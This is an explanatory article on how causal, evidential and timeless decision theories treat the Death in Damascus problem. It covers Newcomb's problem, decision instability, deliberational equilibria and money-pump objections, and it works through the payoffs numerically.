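# How timeless and updateless decision theory handle the Death in Damascus problem

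## What is the Death in Damascus problem?

Death in Damascus is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in the city or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the problem in 1978. Philosophers still discuss it because the more firmly the traveller expects to be in one city, the more reason he seems to have to be in the other. Defenders of two newer theories, Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), hold that a rational traveller need not waver.

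### From folk tale to decision problem

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell of a man who runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks startled, then recovers and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides that night to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at the door of his hiding place. The man protests that he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

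Their source was W. Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1933), which John O'Hara quoted at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934). In Maugham's version, the victim is a merchant's servant who flees from Baghdad to Samarra on a borrowed horse. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of this much older tale to the ninth century and thinks it probably goes back further. The Babylonian Talmud has a closely related story (translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts), in which King Solomon tries to save two of his scribes from the Angel of Death by sending them to Luz, the place where the angel had to collect them.

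In these tales, neither the victim nor anyone helping him knows where the appointment is, so fleeing is a mistake only in hindsight. Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book that lists a time and a place for each person, and a person dies if and only if he is in the listed city at the listed time. The entries are made weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows that the book has an entry for him for tomorrow, but not which city it names. He would take being in Damascus as strong evidence that it names Damascus, and being in Aleppo as strong evidence that it names Aleppo.

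The entry already exists by the time he deliberates, so nothing he does can change it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) makes this explicit in its version of the case, where Death made the prediction yesterday and must stick to it.

To compare the options we need payoffs. Let survival be worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and death $0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost him $1,000. The dollars stand for how much he values each outcome. There are four possible outcomes:

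| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who reason in *Functional Decision Theory* that most people would rather spend their last night with their loved ones than on a camel. Gibbard and Harper's original had no travel cost, so the two cities were equivalent. As Armendt notes, Reed Richter discussed asymmetric versions in 1984. The $1,000 is tiny next to a life, but it gives a man who is certain to die either way a reason to prefer one city.

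### Expected utility and the word "if"

Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that a pass is worth 100 to him and a fail 0, that the effort of studying takes away 10 either way, and that he would pass with probability 0.9 if he studied and 0.5 if he didn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he should study.

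Each of those probabilities is the probability of something *if* he acts in a certain way, and the "if" has more than one meaning. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads on the first toss, that is evidence that the coin favours heads, so the probability of heads on the second toss goes up, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. The probability of one thing "if" another happens can mean how likely the first is given the news that the second has happened. It can also mean how likely the first would be if one made the second happen and the rest of the world responded only through cause and effect.

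Gibbard and Harper begin from the second reading. They write that when a person weighs a major decision, it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. They call a statement of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen" a counterfactual. When using one to make a decision, a person should hold fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman without a parachute stands at the edge of a cliff. She may be so careful that she would never jump without one, so news that she had jumped would be excellent evidence that she had a parachute. But she should not suppose that she would have one if she jumped, because jumping cannot give her one.

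The two readings yield the two main theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world, such as the city in which Death is waiting, and u(a, s) is the value of doing *a* when the state is *s*. P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of *s* given *a*: the probability of both together, divided by the probability of *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

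U(a) = Σₛ P(a □→ s) × u(a, s)

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual, so P(a □→ s) is the probability that *s* would hold if one were to do *a*. Where the act has no influence on the state, this is P(s), which is the same for every act. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity an act's "value", meaning its value as news, and the causal quantity its "utility". Yudkowsky and Soares instead write the causal formula with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets the act by an outside intervention and lets the change spread only to the act's effects. The difference in notation doesn't matter for the cases here.

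The two theories rarely disagree in ordinary life. Studying, for example, is both evidence that a student will pass an exam and a cause of passing it. For the theories to disagree, a case must include a state of the world that is correlated with the act but not caused by it. The standard way to create one is to add a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. Nozick asks you to imagine a predictor that has never, as far as you know, been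 wrong about your choices, and that has often been right about other people's choices in the same situation.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. For the calculation to work, this must mean that the forecast is right for 99 in 100 of the people who take one box and for 99 in 100 of those who take both. High overall accuracy is not enough. If nearly everybody took both boxes, a predictor who wrote "both" every time would have an excellent record, but the forecast would carry no information about any particular person because it would be the same whatever she did.

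If the predictor is 99% accurate in the stronger sense, EDT favours taking only the opaque box. Taking only that box has a value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, while taking both has a value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Under CDT, the predictor's record doesn't affect the comparison, because the boxes are already full or empty and nothing the chooser does now can change that. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected utility of p × $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected utility of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. Taking both boxes *dominates* taking one, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world.

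Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students and found that people tend to think the answer is obvious but disagree about what it is. Those who take one box point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They can even grant that it would be wise to become, ahead of time, someone who takes one box, while insisting that once the prediction has been made, giving up $1,000 gains nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the dominance argument isn't neutral, because comparing the acts while holding the contents of the box fixed already assumes the causal way of imagining the alternatives, which is what the two sides disagree about. That seems right, although the same objection applies to any other way of imagining the alternatives.

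CDT might have fewer supporters if Newcomb's problem were the only test, because much of its support comes from medical cases with a similar structure. Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, and that smokers fell ill more often only because a certain lesion caused both the disease and a love of cigarettes. Taking up smoking would then be evidence of the lesion, so a simple application of EDT counts against it. Yet abstaining would not prevent cancer, and to most people it seems foolish for someone who enjoys smoking to abstain for that reason. Evidential decision theorists have replies, chiefly that an agent who knows her own desires already has any evidence her act could provide. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish the two. A case in which CDT itself seems to go wrong is therefore of some importance.

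### Why the traveller's case is different

In both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, a prediction fixes the state of the world before the agent chooses, but the payoffs differ. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor wrote. In Death in Damascus, fleeing is better by $999,000 if Death is in Damascus, and staying is better by $1,001,000 if Death is in Aleppo. Neither act dominates the other, so the traveller can't use CDT to choose from the payoffs alone. He first needs probabilities for where Death is, and his best evidence about that is where he himself expects to be.

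The chooser in Newcomb's problem also learns something from her own deliberation. As she becomes surer that she will take both boxes, she becomes surer that the opaque one is empty. As Armendt observes, this gives her no reason to think that she would do better to take one, so she can settle on taking both. The traveller cannot settle on either city in this way, because as he leans towards one, he learns that Death is probably there, which is a reason to lean towards the other.

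The traveller's trouble arises because each choice is evidence for the state in which that choice is worse. The lack of a dominant act would not cause this trouble by itself. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no dominant act either, since carrying it is better in rain and worse in dry weather. But her decision to carry it is not evidence that the day will be dry, so she can rely on the forecast. It is also not enough that the choice carries information. If the figure with the appointment book were a benefactor who handed out $1,000,000 in the predicted city, expecting to go to Aleppo would be a reason to go there, and expecting to stay would be a reason to stay.

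This is *decision instability*, in which expecting to take any option makes another look better. Gibbard and Harper say of the doomed man, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives a more technical definition, on which a problem is unstable when it has no dominant act and no ratifiable one. An option is *ratifiable*, a term from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. For a causal decision theorist, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither staying in Damascus nor fleeing to Aleppo is.

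All of this relies on the causal reading of "if". A traveller who expects to be in Aleppo prefers Damascus because he imagines himself there while Death still waits in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper think he is right to imagine this, since the entry in the book was made in the past and he cannot influence it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to imagine this when he knows that Death's predictions are accurate.

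## Why does causal decision theory keep changing its answer?

Under CDT, the traveller's choice depends on a single number: his credence, or degree of belief, that Death is in Damascus. Call it *p*. If he stays, he survives only if Death is in Aleppo, so staying has an expected utility of (1 − p) × $1,000,000. If he flees, he survives only if Death is in Damascus, and he pays for the journey either way, so fleeing has an expected utility of p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The two are equal when

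(1 − p) × 1,000,000 = p × 1,000,000 − 1,000

which gives 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. At that point each city is worth $499,500 to him. If *p* is any higher he should flee, and if it is any lower he should stay. Without the cost of the journey, the balance would be at exactly one half.

The calculation doesn't settle the traveller's choice, because *p* depends on what he expects to do, and the calculation changes that expectation.

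### Carl goes back and forth

Yudkowsky and Soares follow a causal agent called Carl through the problem, assuming that Death predicts perfectly. Carl's credence *p* that Death is in Damascus should then equal his credence that he will stay there. Suppose he starts 90% sure that he will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he decides to flee. He notices this decision and becomes, say, 99% sure that he will be in Aleppo. Now *p* is 0.01, so fleeing is worth only $9,000 and staying $990,000. He decides to stay, notices that decision, and has to start again.

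Carl's arithmetic is correct. Each decision is right given the beliefs he based it on, but making the decision gives him a new belief under which it is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways the man's deliberation could go. He could keep believing that he will stay in Damascus even as he rides to Aleppo. He could keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives. He could stop after some number of rounds and go to the city the last round favored. Or he could leave the choice to a process that Death can predict but he cannot, and remain uncertain about what he will do. Nobody recommends the first two, but causal decision theorists have defended versions of the other two.

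### Neither city is ratifiable

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to repair EDT. According to Khan, Jeffrey hoped that evidential decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if they judged their acts by the beliefs and desires they expect to have after deciding. A causal decision theorist can apply the same test to the traveller by supposing each decision in turn and working out how good it would then be to go to each city.

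| Supposed decision | Credence that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | $0 | $999,000 |
| Flee | 0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

In each row the other city looks better, so neither option is ratifiable.

This can happen even if Death sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose his predictions are right with probability *r*, whichever city the traveller chooses. A traveller who is sure he will stay has p = r, and he would rather flee if *r* is above 0.5005. A traveller who is sure he will flee has p = 1 − r, and he would rather stay if *r* is above 0.4995. Both cities are therefore unratifiable if *r* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

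If a rational choice has to be ratifiable, the traveller cannot rationally go to either city, and those are his only options. Causal decision theorists who want to keep the requirement have therefore looked for something between deciding to stay and deciding to flee.

### Letting deliberation settle

Carl's beliefs swing from near-certainty of one choice to near-certainty of the other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a deliberator should move by degrees. When an act looks better than the agent's current expectation of how things will turn out, he becomes somewhat more confident that he will do it, and he adjusts his other beliefs to match. Skyrms says that a rule of this kind "seeks the good". For two acts, the simplest version makes the speed of the change proportional to the difference in expected utility. If *q* is the traveller's credence that he will stay, then

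dq/dt = k × [U(stay) − U(flee)]

where *k* is a positive constant that fixes how fast he changes his mind. If Death is perfect, *p* equals *q*, and the expression in brackets is 1,001,000 − 2,000,000q. This is positive when *q* is below 0.5005 and negative when it is above. Wherever the traveller starts, his credence moves towards 0.5005 and comes to rest there.

A traveller who revises his beliefs in separate steps may still swing back and forth. If each step takes him halfway to the balance point, his credence goes from 0.9 to about 0.70, then 0.60, then 0.55. If each step takes him one and a half times the distance, he overshoots, going from 0.9 to about 0.30, then 0.60, then 0.45, but the swings get smaller. If each step takes him twice the distance or more, he never settles. Armendt notes that continuous rules which seek the good always reach the balance point in Death in Damascus, and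 that stepwise rules also reach it under plausible conditions, such as revisions that get smaller over time.

The balance point depends on the payoffs. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and the journey subtracts 1, so the two cities are equally good at p = 0.55. She says that when Death is 99% reliable, a causal deliberator settles on a 0.474 probability of fleeing, but her payoffs imply about 0.45.

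Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) argues that a rational person should be at the balance point because she should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, a maxim he takes from Edith Piaf's song. In his example, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny would like them dead, but he would much rather not die himself. He thinks it very unlikely that he is a psychopath, so CDT favours pressing. Yet only a psychopath would be at all likely to press the button, so once Johnny is sure he will press it, he wishes he had decided not to. If he deliberates gradually, he ends up with a credence of roughly one in ten that he will press it, and at that point he has no reason to prefer either act.

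Arntzenius defines making a "mixed decision" as having those credences at the end of deliberation. He does not mean that the agent uses a randomizing device in his head. People hardly ever have such a device, he says, and a person who had one would face a different decision problem with many more options. His theory therefore evaluates a person's credences about what he will do, not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd.

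Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a balance point exists. When there is only one credence to revise, a graph can show why the theorem holds. The traveller's present credence runs along the bottom and his revised credence up the side, both from 0 to 1. If small changes in the first produce only small changes in the second, the graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the two credences are equal, so there is at least one credence that revision leaves unchanged. Arntzenius concludes that an ideally rational person would be in this state from the start, and that the story about gradual deliberation is only a "crutch" for seeing that the state exists.

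James Joyce reaches the same point in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012). According to Armendt, Joyce's argument rests on a rule he calls Full Information, under which an agent should not act until he has taken account of all the free evidence that bears on his decision. Each time the traveller compares the cities, he learns something about where he is likely to go, and so about where Death is likely to be. This evidence is free, so he must use it and compare the cities again. He stops getting new evidence of this kind only when he reaches the balance point, and his beliefs are not good enough to act on until then. Joyce thus derives the requirement to be in balance from an obligation not to ignore evidence, whereas Arntzenius makes it a requirement of practical rationality.

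In Simon Huttegger's model, from *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, deliberation can also change how strongly each act counts as evidence about the state of the world. The idea comes from Ellery Eells, who used it to defend EDT in cases like that of the smoker. Whatever Death saw in the traveller can influence the choice only through the traveller's beliefs and desires, so once the traveller knows these completely, his act should give him no further evidence about where Death is. Huttegger built the model for EDT and applied it to Newcomb's problem, where it leads an evidential chooser to take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

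Khan extends the model to Death in Damascus to see whether the two theories agree there as well. Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and *y* the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller flees. Staying is then worth 1,000,000x and fleeing is worth 999,000 − 1,000,000y, so the two are equal when x + y = 0.999. Khan calls the points that satisfy this equation the plane of indifference. During deliberation, *x* and *y* move towards each other. If they move at the same rate, their sum stays constant, so a traveller who starts with a sum above 0.999 ends up certain that he will stay, and one who starts below it ends up certain that he will flee.

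Small differences in Death's accuracy can therefore reverse the result. If Death is right about 99% of those who stay and 99% of those who flee, *x* is 0.01, *y* is 0.99, and the traveller stays. If Death is right about only 98% of those who flee, the sum drops to 0.99 and the traveller flees. Deliberation would reach Joyce's balance point only by following a particular path, and Khan concludes that the model does not reconcile the two theories here.

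The model also seems a poor fit for a Death who always predicts correctly. However well the traveller knows his own mind, Death will still be in Aleppo if he goes there, so his choice remains evidence of where Death will be. Khan reports that Huttegger himself allows that the model can fail in this way, for example when a predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides.

### What the traveller does at the balance point

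With *p* at 0.5005, the traveller values each city at $499,500, and CDT gives him no reason to prefer one. According to Armendt, Joyce advises him to pick one arbitrarily. Khan adds that a traveller with a suitable chance device could use it to stay with the same probability as his settled credence, and that this would be his only ratifiable act. But she also notes that at the balance point every other way of choosing has the same expected utility. However he chooses, a Death who predicts perfectly will be in the city he goes to.

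The tie between Aleppo and Damascus may not last. If the traveller picks Aleppo and then notices himself saddling the camel, he has gained, without any effort, new evidence that makes Damascus look better. Under Joyce's rule, it seems he should then change his mind. He can avoid this only if he chooses too late to reconsider or stops thinking about the choice.

A more basic worry is how to value being undecided. Skyrms takes its value to be the average of what the two acts are worth, weighted by how likely the agent is to do each. On that assumption, the traveller's indecision at the balance point is worth $499,500, the same as each city. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what happens if Death can foresee how the indecision will end. The traveller then knows that if he remains undecided he will die, either in Damascus or, at a cost of $1,000,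 in Aleppo, so his indecision is worth about −$500. But he doesn't know which city he will end up in, so he doesn't know where Death is, and deciding on either city still seems to give him about an even chance of survival. Both cities therefore look better than remaining undecided, and there is no balance point.

Schwarz sharpens the difficulty by supposing that Death always foresees where an undecided traveller will end up but predicts outright decisions correctly only 60% of the time. The traveller therefore has a 40% chance of living if he makes up his mind and no chance if he stays undecided. It seems he should choose either city outright, although neither choice would be ratifiable.

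One could reply with Arntzenius that "indecision" is only a set of credences, not a state that brings about an act by some chancy process. Schwarz objects that a theory about what the agent should *expect* to do doesn't connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, and he wants decision theory to make that connection so that one could use it to build an ideal agent. He adds that the problem comes back if Death's sister is watching the traveller and will kill him as soon as he ends up unsure what he will do.

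In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued that the defenders of deliberation should not count indecision as an option. If it were one, their theory would both require and forbid the traveller to be undecided between the cities. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an option, but replied that a theory that requires it still has to take into account what happens to people who are undecided. He considers whether, in such cases, everything is forbidden, decision theory gives no answer, or some backup rule applies, but he doesn't settle on one.

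### Armendt's defence of instability

Armendt thinks that CDT needs none of this machinery. At each moment, the theory correctly ranks the traveller's acts given his beliefs at that moment, and the ranking changes when he learns something new. We can still trust an adviser who changes his advice because of relevant news rather than for no reason. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's own deliberation produces that news.

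Armendt develops this view in reply to an objection by Andy Egan. In one of Egan's cases, Mary is considering whether to shoot a rival. She is a good shot and expects she would hit him, but she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Egan says that CDT tells Mary to shoot even though she can confidently expect shooting to turn out worse for her than holding back, and that this is plainly irrational. According to Armendt, Egan has combined advice from one time with beliefs from another. Mary should shoot given her initial belief that she would hit, but by the time she expects to miss, CDT favours not shooting. Armendt adds that Egan has no good reason to end her deliberation there, because if she now expects to hold back, she has reason to think she doesn't have the lesion. Another defence, *Intentions and instability*, holds that Egan's objection fails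 if the options people choose between are intentions.

Armendt does not require the traveller to reach the balance point. If he gets tired or has other things to do, it can be rational to stop early and act on the beliefs he has by then. Suppose he stops while he is still 90% sure that he will stay. Armendt thinks he should flee, because CDT favours fleeing given his present beliefs, but Joyce thinks beliefs that leave out freely available evidence don't justify either choice. They agree more in practice, because Armendt also recommends a shortcut. Anyone who recognises that a problem is unstable, and knows that deliberation would end in a tie, can skip the deliberation and "just pick".

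The traveller knows he will regret whichever city he picks. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a decision, whereas Armendt and Joyce do not. Armendt's position seems reasonable here, because regret that follows either choice can't help the traveller decide between them. Armendt is also right that a recommendation can change without having been wrong, but it does not follow that each recommendation was good. If CDT assigns the wrong value to an act even when the traveller's beliefs are accurate and complete, updating those beliefs will not correct the error.

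### The survival ticket

*Death in Damascus*, an article on the reference website Arbital, tests this with a bet. The traveller must choose a city and, at the same time, decide whether to buy a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. He therefore has four options: either city, with or without the ticket. The ticket never pays out because Death always finds him.

A causal agent still buys the ticket. At the balance point, it adds 0.4995 × $11 − $1, or about $4.49, to the expected utility of staying, and 0.5005 × $11 − $1, or about $4.51, to that of fleeing, so he expects to do better with the ticket whichever city he picks. (The ticket itself moves the balance point by less than a hundred-millionth.) Once he has chosen, he realises that the ticket is worthless and would sell it back for a cent, which would leave him 99 cents poorer.

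An agent who never settled would make the same mistake. The ticket looks worth buying whenever the chance of survival seems to be more than 1 in 11, and at least one city will look at least 50% safe however the traveller divides his credence between them. When *p* is 0.9 in mid-cycle, for example, Carl would think that buying the ticket to Aleppo gained him $8.90.

Yudkowsky raised this problem with Joyce in conversation. Joyce's rule about free evidence does not solve it, because the traveller already knows that Death will be wherever he goes and isn't missing any evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make a similar argument about a paid coin toss, say the fault lies in how the traveller gets from belief to choice. He believes that he is certain to die, but he compares the cities by imagining cases in which Death stays put, and in those he often lives.

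The timing of the offer also matters. If somebody offered the traveller the same ticket an hour before he chose a city, he would turn it down. He would treat his later choice as one more uncertain fact about the world, perfectly correlated with Death's location, and so put his chance of survival at zero. When the ticket is part of the choice itself, he puts that chance at about one half, although he has learned nothing in between.

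A causal decision theorist can defend the purchase. Death is already in one of the two cities, nothing the traveller does can move him, and in one of them the ticket would pay. The same kind of reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 can say that the opaque box was already empty and that taking it alone would have left her with nothing. The ticket buyer has no such excuse, because he could have gone to the same city without the ticket and been $1 better off, even with Death where he was.

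### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a similar case without a perfect predictor. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so on average he gets back 75 cents for his dollar.

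The causal buyer reasons that at least one box is always full, because the seller fills one box if she expects him to buy the other, and both if she expects him to buy neither. His probabilities that the first box is full and that the second is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least one half. Buying that box has an expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth $0, so he buys.

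In a second version, the seller approaches him the day before and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He knows that he would otherwise buy a box the next day and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. This guarantees a loss, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

Causal decision theorists can blame the predictor when they leave Newcomb's problem with less money, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer voluntarily loses money he could have kept by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that other people have a reason to set up such a scheme, because it is profitable.

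Armendt's advice to act on current beliefs does not protect the buyer, because at least one box looks worth buying whatever his beliefs are. Ratifiability does not give him an answer either, because if he expects to buy one box he would rather have the other, and if he expects to buy neither he thinks that both are full. A buyer who could randomise in a way the seller couldn't foresee would make money on average, but Oesterheld and Conitzer address this by having the seller leave both boxes empty when she predicts that he will randomise.

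*More troublesome sequential choices*, a reply by Schwarz, denies that CDT commits anyone to the purchase. Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer judge the boxes by the beliefs the buyer holds before deliberating. In his preferred version of CDT, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the buyer already knows what he has chosen. None of the three options meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer will profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee it, there is no balance point, and Schwarz says that buying nothing is then intuitively better.

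Most people would share that intuition, but it can't come from the causal calculation, in which declining never has the highest expected utility. Schwarz could accept this, since he also considers that the norms of rationality may give no guidance in such cases. CDT would then neither recommend the losing purchase nor advise against it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider larger changes to the theory. In one, a buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. He then declines to buy either box, because each might well be empty. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the traveller in Damascus reasoned this way and thought Death might well be in either city, the worst case would be $0 for staying and −$1,000 for fleeing, and the ticket would lower each by another dollar. He would stay in Damascus and not buy the ticket.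 But he would have to give up a principle that some philosophers regard as a requirement of rationality: if one bet pays exactly when another does not, an agent should always be willing to take at least one of them.

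## How does timeless decision theory predict the results of a choice?

A traveller who buys the survival ticket believes that Death will be wherever he goes, yet he values each city by imagining that Death may be in the other one. Timeless decision theory has him imagine his alternatives differently. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) extends Judea Pearl's causal diagrams to include the unknown answers to calculations. It treats the agent's decision as one of these answers.

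### Causal diagrams and "do"

In a causal diagram, nodes stand for variables, and arrows run from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In Yudkowsky's example, the season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery.

Each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it, so one can calculate the probability of a whole situation one step at a time. Yudkowsky supposes that there is a 25% chance that it is summer, and that in summer there is an 80% chance that a day is dry and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on. If it is dry and the sprinkler is on, the pavement has a 99% chance of being damp, and a damp pavement has an 80% chance of being treacherous. Multiplying the five numbers gives a chance of just under 5% that all five conditions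 hold. The last two probabilities don't depend on the season, because it affects the pavement only through the rain and the sprinkler.

The diagram also distinguishes observing an event from causing it. Suppose it is summer and, for simplicity, that the pavement is wet exactly when it is raining or the sprinkler is on. The probability of rain is 20%, and the probability of a wet pavement is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise her probability of rain from 20% to 0.20 ÷ 0.44, or about 45%. If she wets the pavement herself with a bucket of water, the probability of rain stays at 20%.

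Pearl writes the second case as do(wet). To calculate its results, one deletes every arrow that leads into the chosen node, gives the node its new value, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The change then spreads only along the arrows that lead out of that node. The pavement becomes more slippery, but the season, the rain and the sprinkler keep their old probabilities.

A causal decision theorist applies "do" to his own act. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's state of mind yesterday has one arrow to Death's prediction and another to the traveller's choice today. When he considers fleeing, he deletes the arrow into his choice and sets the choice to "flee". This cuts the only link between where he goes and where Death is, so Death's location keeps the probability it had before.

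### Two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks that diagrams of this kind leave something out. He begins with an ordinary case of correlation at a distance. Somebody rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. The totals are correlated. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must contain at least a 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. But the totals are independent once the number in the envelopes, their common cause, is known, so someone who has already read a slip learns nothing about the total on Neptune from the total in Mongolia.

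Now suppose two calculators replace the helpers, and each is about to compute 678 × 987. They will display their answers at the same moment, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them. You have inspected every transistor in both and are satisfied that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone you trust has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely.

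You know everything relevant about the physical state of both machines, but their displays are still not independent for you, because two working calculators don't give different answers to the same sum. A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is therefore not worth even 10 cents. If the displays were independent, as they would be if the machines were like the dice, you would think that outcome had a 25% chance, and the ticket would be worth $25. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168 is worth buying for $2, because the displays will agree and the ticket is certain to pay. If the displays were independent, it would be worth only about $1.58.

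The calculators are alike because they came from the same factory, but this doesn't explain the remaining correlation, since you have already learned everything relevant about the machines by inspecting them. You still don't know the answer to 678 × 987, and you couldn't have learned it from the inspection without also working out what the machines would do. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display. You can't observe this node directly, but you can learn its value, and so what both displays will show, by seeing either display or doing the calculation on a pocket calculator at home.

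Yudkowsky claims that a number can have arrows in a causal diagram because our uncertainty about a calculation behaves there like uncertainty about a cause. He takes no position on whether numbers exist in a realm of their own. An agent who could see all the logical consequences of her beliefs would not need a node for the calculation. Some statisticians would object that a fixed product can't have a probability, since it either is 669,186 or isn't. Yudkowsky replies that a person who had to stake her life on the answer would still need to decide how confident to be, and decision theory needs a number for that confidence.

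Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. An algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", gives different answers for different inputs. A computation includes its input, so "multiply 678 by 987" gives the same answer wherever anyone carries it out.

### The decision as an answer

Yudkowsky's second addition is a node for the agent's decision, which he treats as the output of a computation. In a standard diagram, nothing leads into the variable that an experimenter sets, as though her decision had no cause. This works if her decision is unrelated to anything else that affects the result, but people find that hard to ensure. For example, someone testing whether wet pavements cause rain might wait until the rain had stopped before pouring the water. Medical researchers therefore toss coins or use a random-number program to decide which patients get a drug.

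When there is a predictor, the agent's decision is clearly related to other things in the problem. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the player, Andy, has a mind that runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., has the copy make the choice, and fills or empties the opaque box according to what the copy does. At 8 a.m. Andy makes his own choice. As with the two calculators, an observer could inspect Andy and his copy at the start and still not know what they will choose, but she would know that they will choose the same thing. Her diagram needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

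The same diagram fits Death in Damascus if Death predicts by working out what the traveller will decide. The central node is the output of the traveller's *decision function*, the abstract computation that takes his beliefs and goals and returns a choice. One arrow runs from this node to the entry in Death's book, and another to the city he goes to.

Yudkowsky wants decision theorists to talk about *determining* outcomes instead of *changing* them. He discusses the mathematics writer Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the player wins the million only if a large number, written on paper in plain view, is prime. The predictor chose a prime if it expected her to take one box. Gardner says that she obviously can't make the number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that she can't change her own decision either, because she will only ever make one. She still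 determines it by deciding. On his view, the traveller's decision determines the entry in the book in the same sense, because the entry and the journey both follow from the output of one computation. That output isn't tied to a particular time, so the traveller doesn't have to reach back and alter the book.
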